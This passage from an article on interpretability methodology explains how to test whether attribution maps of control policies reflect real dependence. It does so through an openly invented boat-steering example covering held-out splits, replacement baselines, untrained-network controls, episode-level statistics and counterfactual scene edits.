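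*ResCue* (2026) reports firmer numbers, from 100 episodes per task and condition. Its policy receives an extra input mask that marks the object to pick up. Success was 56.5 percent with the correct mask, 46.9 percent with no mask and 24.6 percent with a mask on the wrong object. A removal test would therefore estimate the policy's dependence on the mask at about 10 percentage points, and a substitution test at about 32. The policy can use the camera image to partly make up for a missing mask, but a wrong mask misdirects it.

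Attention that follows the right object isn't enough either, because the policy may still reach for the wrong place. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) moved a wine bottle and found that attention from the bottle's name shifted towards the new position in only one of three related policies, π0.5. It argues that shortcuts tied to the instruction can override what a policy sees, even when the policy has located the bottle. *PerturBot* (2026) therefore requires a policy's action to stay the same when only irrelevant details change, and to change when the relevant evidence does. The second requirement is needed because a policy that replays one memorised movement would meet the first.

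## A worked test of one random-looking map

Suppose a policy steers a boat across a river to a dock. The game, the policy and all the results are invented to show one test from start to finish. The policy has no memory. It sees one 64-by-64-pixel frame at a time and steers left, steers right or goes straight. Its gradient map puts 55 percent of the weight on 82 pixels, or 2 percent of the frame, scattered over open water that looks plain grey to a person.

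The water could matter for two reasons. The current runs left or right, depending on the episode, and changes the shading of the ripples too slightly for a person to notice. If the policy infers the current from the shading, it is using a hidden pattern that would also help on a new river. But each of the 100 training levels has its own arrangement of ripples and its own sunken rocks, which never appear on the screen. The policy might use the ripples as a memorised cue to which level it is in and where the rocks are. The map could also be wrong, meaning that the policy does not depend on the water.

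### Choosing pixels on one set of states and testing on another

The tester records 400 episodes and takes one random state from each. The tester then uses the average map over the first 200 states to choose the 82 pixels, and the other 200 states to test them.

Using the same states to choose the pixels and to test them would make the pixels look more important than they are. Suppose no pixel matters and the scores are noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest 2 percent of 4,096 scores would still average about 2.4, but the same pixels would average about 0 on new states. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, warn of this "winner's curse". Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, give an example from a brain scan without a tumour. An ordinary test for a difference between the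 region a map had marked and the same region of a healthy scan gave a p-value of 0.00. After they corrected for how the region was chosen, the p-value was 0.43. Their test is about the scan rather than what the network relies on, but the bias is the same.

The tester splits the data by episode because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Treating such measurements as independent is called pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12 percent of the papers in one issue of a leading journal and suspected it in another 36 percent. If the tester took ten frames from each of 20 episodes, and measurements from the same episode had a correlation of 0.8, the 200 frames would be worth only about 24 independent ones:

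200 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) ≈ 24

Splitting the data can't correct for unrepresentative recordings. If the current was weak in all 400 episodes, for example, the results may not hold when it is strong.

### Turning the pixels black

The tester sets the 82 pixels to zero in each test state. The log-probability of the action the policy had chosen falls by 1.9 on average, which would lower a probability of 0.8 to 0.12.

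The tester also blackens 999 random sets of 82 water pixels, scattered in the same way, and the average fall is 1.7, enough to take 0.8 down to 0.15. Most of the effect therefore comes from having black dots on the water, which never happens in the game, and hardly depends on where the dots are. So the earlier fall is not, on its own, strong evidence for the map.

The 0.2 difference between 1.9 and 1.7 doesn't measure how much the marked pixels contribute. Once the dots have disrupted the policy, it may no longer respond normally to anything in the frame, which could hide a real dependence on those pixels. The result neither supports the map nor shows that it is wrong.

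### Copying values from similar real states

Next, the tester looks for recorded states from other episodes in which the boat and the dock are in nearly the same places, and copies the 82 pixel values from one of them. The current and the level may differ. The log-probability now falls by 0.42, compared with an average of 0.06 for the random sets. Three of the 999 random sets do at least as well as the marked one, so

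p = (3 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.004

The total effect is much smaller than with black pixels, but the marked pixels now have seven times the average effect of a random set, up from 1.1 times. The test takes 200,000 runs of the network, which is quick for a small policy.

Burns and colleagues use the same formula for a different comparison. They take one set of inputs, draw many replacement values for those inputs from a model of the data, and count how often the output is at least as high as the original. This tests whether the inputs' real values support the output unusually strongly, while the boat test checks whether the marked pixels matter more than other pixels. A policy that relied equally on all the water could pass their test and fail the boat test.

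The replacement values are the weak point of both tests. In some of the altered boat frames, 82 pixels indicate a left current while the rest of the water indicates a right current, and the policy might be reacting to that mismatch. Replacing random sets of pixels also creates mismatches and has little effect, but the mismatch could be greater at the marked pixels if the shading is strongest there. *Black Box FDR* (2018), on a related test, states that its guarantees require the true distribution of the replaced values, which nobody has in practice. *The Holdout Randomization Test for Feature Selection in Black Box Models* (2018) reports that a poor estimate of that distribution made its p-values too large, so the errors were mostly missed effects. That result supports trusting a small p-value, but it may not hold for copied pixels.

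It helps to look at the altered frames to see whether the replacement looks natural. Anyone can do this with the pictures from Burns and colleagues, who tested a photograph of two impalas in which LIME had marked only the animal on the left. Replacing that animal with plausible scenery barely changed the classifier's confidence, while replacing the one on the right lowered it greatly.

The fall of 0.42 may instead understate how much the policy depends on the current, because thousands of other water pixels also carry information about it. If replacing the marked pixels had had no more effect than replacing random sets of pixels, the tester would have had to replace all the water before dismissing the map.

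### An untrained network and a second attribution method

The tester then makes maps for 20 untrained copies of the policy, each with different random weights. The 82 pixels get 2.3 percent of the attribution on average, close to their 2 percent share of the frame. Copying real values into them affects an untrained copy about as much as doing the same to a typical random set of pixels. The tester compares ranks here because an untrained policy's probabilities barely change however the frame is altered.

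These results suggest that training produced the dependence. If the untrained copies had also reacted most strongly to the same 82 pixels, the trained policy would still depend on them, but the dependence might come from the network's design. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests testing partly trained copies and copies with only one block of layers randomised. For the boat policy, these tests could show when the dependence appeared during training and which layers it relies on.

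For the second method, the tester replaces one pixel at a time with real values and records the change in log-probability. Of the 82 highest-scoring pixels, 47 are also in the original set. Two random sets of 82 pixels would share fewer than two on average, or just over two if both methods favoured the water, which covers about 3,000 pixels.

This agreement makes it unlikely that the map comes from a quirk of the gradient calculation, but the second method uses the same replacement values as the previous test and would share any fault in them. Disagreement would have been hard to interpret. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output and score the same units, then comparing their baselines and rules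 for missing inputs, and then measuring each method's approximation error. A researcher should report a real disagreement only if all of these match.

### Running whole episodes

Changing one action may not affect whether the boat arrives, so the tester runs 500 episodes in each of three conditions, with the same starting positions and currents, and copies in real values at every frame.

| Condition | Boat reaches the dock |
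|---|---|
| Normal frames | 455 of 500 (91%) |
| Marked pixels replaced | 370 of 500 (74%) |
| Random sets replaced | 450 of 500 (90%) |

The 95 percent interval for the difference between the first two rows, in percentage points, is

17 ± 1.96 · √(91 · 9 / 500 + 74 · 26 / 500) = 17 ± 4.6

Replacing the marked pixels lowers performance by 16 points more than replacing random sets of pixels, with an interval of ±4.7, so copying alone doesn't explain the loss.

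With 20 episodes per condition, the interval around the 17 points would have been ±23, and the tester could have concluded almost nothing. Samples this small are common in robotics. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, found that among papers that reported the number of trials per condition, the most common number was 10. It also notes that 20 trials per condition are too few to distinguish two methods whose success rates differ by 20 points.

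Matching the starting conditions makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that 95 starts succeed only with normal frames and 10 succeed only with the marked pixels replaced. The difference is still 85 episodes, or 17 points, but the interval narrows to ±3.7 points. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, uses the same design with 8,000 pairs of cases. It applies the exact McNemar test, which uses only the pairs whose outcome changed and tests whether changes in either direction are equally likely.

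A test on a real robot needs further precautions. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) recommends defining success in advance, alternating between conditions within one session, and not telling the evaluator which condition is running. One of the team's shirt-folding policies had succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four starting arrangements. After they reorganised the lab, it failed in all 8 attempts from the same arrangements. A tester who had run the normal episodes before such a reorganisation and the altered ones afterwards would have blamed the altered pixels for the failures.

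The boat results show that success depends on the marked pixels, at least when they are replaced with values from other real states. The results fit both explanations of the water, since the copied pixels could give the policy wrong information about the current or the water level. Even if success had stayed at 91 percent, the policy might still have used the pixels, because it could have gotten the same information from elsewhere in the frame.

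### Changing the water and predicting the action

To separate the two explanations, the tester has the game itself redraw the water. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) puts specific hypotheses that a test could refute first among its recommendations. Atrey and colleagues' three-part form for claims about saliency maps works well here:

- The water pixels are salient, so the policy has learned to read the current from them, and it steers against the current.
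- The water pixels are salient, so the policy has learned to recognise the level from them, and it steers around rocks it has memorised.

The tester takes 200 new states in which the policy steers left or right and writes down a predicted action for each before running anything. In one experiment, the game draws the water for the opposite current but keeps the level's ripples. If the policy uses the current, it should steer the other way. In the other experiment, the game draws another training level's ripples but keeps the current. If the policy recognises levels, it should take the action it takes at the same place in that other level. The tester uses only pairs of levels where the policy's actions at that place differ.

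| Change to the water | Policy takes the predicted action |
|---|---|
| Opposite current, same ripples | 158 of 200 |
| Another level's ripples, same current | 9 of 200 |

A disrupted policy that chose at random among its three actions would match a prediction about 67 times in 200. In the first experiment, the policy matched the prediction far more often. In the second, it nearly always kept its original action. The policy therefore uses a hidden pattern, the shading that shows the current, and the random-looking map correctly marked the water.

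Giving the policy false information also avoids part of the redundancy problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a tiny network with the same redundancy as the braking policy that could rely on either a car's tail lights or its outline. The network's input turns on two units, and either one is enough to turn on the output. Switching on one unit at a time while the input is off changes the output each time and so reveals both connections, whereas switching the units off one at a time would miss them. Similarly, a false current can reveal a dependence that the tester would miss by only removing the true current.

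The experiment doesn't show that the 82 pixels matter more than the rest, because it changes all the water. The evidence for that still comes from the copied values. The opposite current might also make the whole river slightly brighter, in which case the policy could be reacting to brightness. Brightening the river without changing the current would test that, but no experiment can rule out properties that nobody thought to vary.

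### From results to conclusions

The tests are ordered from least to most demanding. The first three require only recorded states and the network, running whole episodes requires a working game, and redrawing the water requires control over how the game draws its frames.

| Conclusion | Black pixels or tiny changes | Values from real states | Untrained copies and second method | Whole episodes | Redrawn scene |
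|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact of the attribution method | Same effect as random sets | Same effect as random sets, even with likely backups replaced too | Untrained copies give the same map, or the second method marks other pixels | No extra failures | Action stays the same |
| Sensitivity without use in play | Larger effect than random sets | Same effect as random sets, even with likely backups replaced too | Either result | No extra failures | Action stays the same |
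| Real use of a hidden pattern | Either result | Larger effect | Only the trained policy reacts, and both methods mark the pixels | Extra failures, on new levels too | Predicted action, on new levels too |
| Real use of a memorised cue | Either result | Larger effect | Only the trained policy reacts, and both methods mark the pixels | Extra failures, mainly on training levels | Action that fits the level whose cue is on screen |
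| Undecided | Either result | Effect depends on how the tester chose the values | Either result | Interval includes both no loss and a serious loss | No clear prediction, or an action nobody predicted |

The first column includes tiny changes because a gradient map can be accurate for them even when blacking out the marked pixels reveals no effect. Before calling a map an artifact, a tester should nudge the marked pixels slightly in the direction of the gradient.

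Results may fall between the rows. If copied values change individual actions but cause no extra failures, the policy uses the pixels for some decisions, and the tester can conclude only that any effect on success is small. With 500 episodes per condition and success near 91 percent in both, the confidence interval for the difference in success rates is about ±3.5 points, so a 3-point drop could go undetected.

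### Comparison with published protocols

Published protocols cover parts of this procedure. Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist, which they offer as a proposal, is the most detailed on the map itself. To follow it for the boat, a researcher would report that the map explains the log-probability of the chosen action and scores single pixels, and would say where the replacement values came from. The checklist also includes a measure of stability. The boat tests lack one, but the researcher could add it by recomputing the map on slightly noisy frames. The checklist is for attribution studies in general and includes no test of whole episodes.

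*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits the evidence rather than pick one. If the boat's tester had stopped after the whole episodes, the report should have named both the current and the memorised levels.

A single overall score would be a poor substitute for the separate results. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, average a map's stability and its fidelity into a "Trust Score". They describe a fidelity near 1 as a sign that removing the top inputs noticeably shifts the prediction, but their formula is

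fidelity = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top inputs)| / |f(x)|

which equals 1 when removing those inputs changes nothing. With f as the probability of the boat's action, a fall of 0.42 in log-probability gives the marked pixels a fidelity of about 0.66, and a fall of 0.06 gives a random set about 0.94. The formula would therefore rate a random map above the one that found the current.
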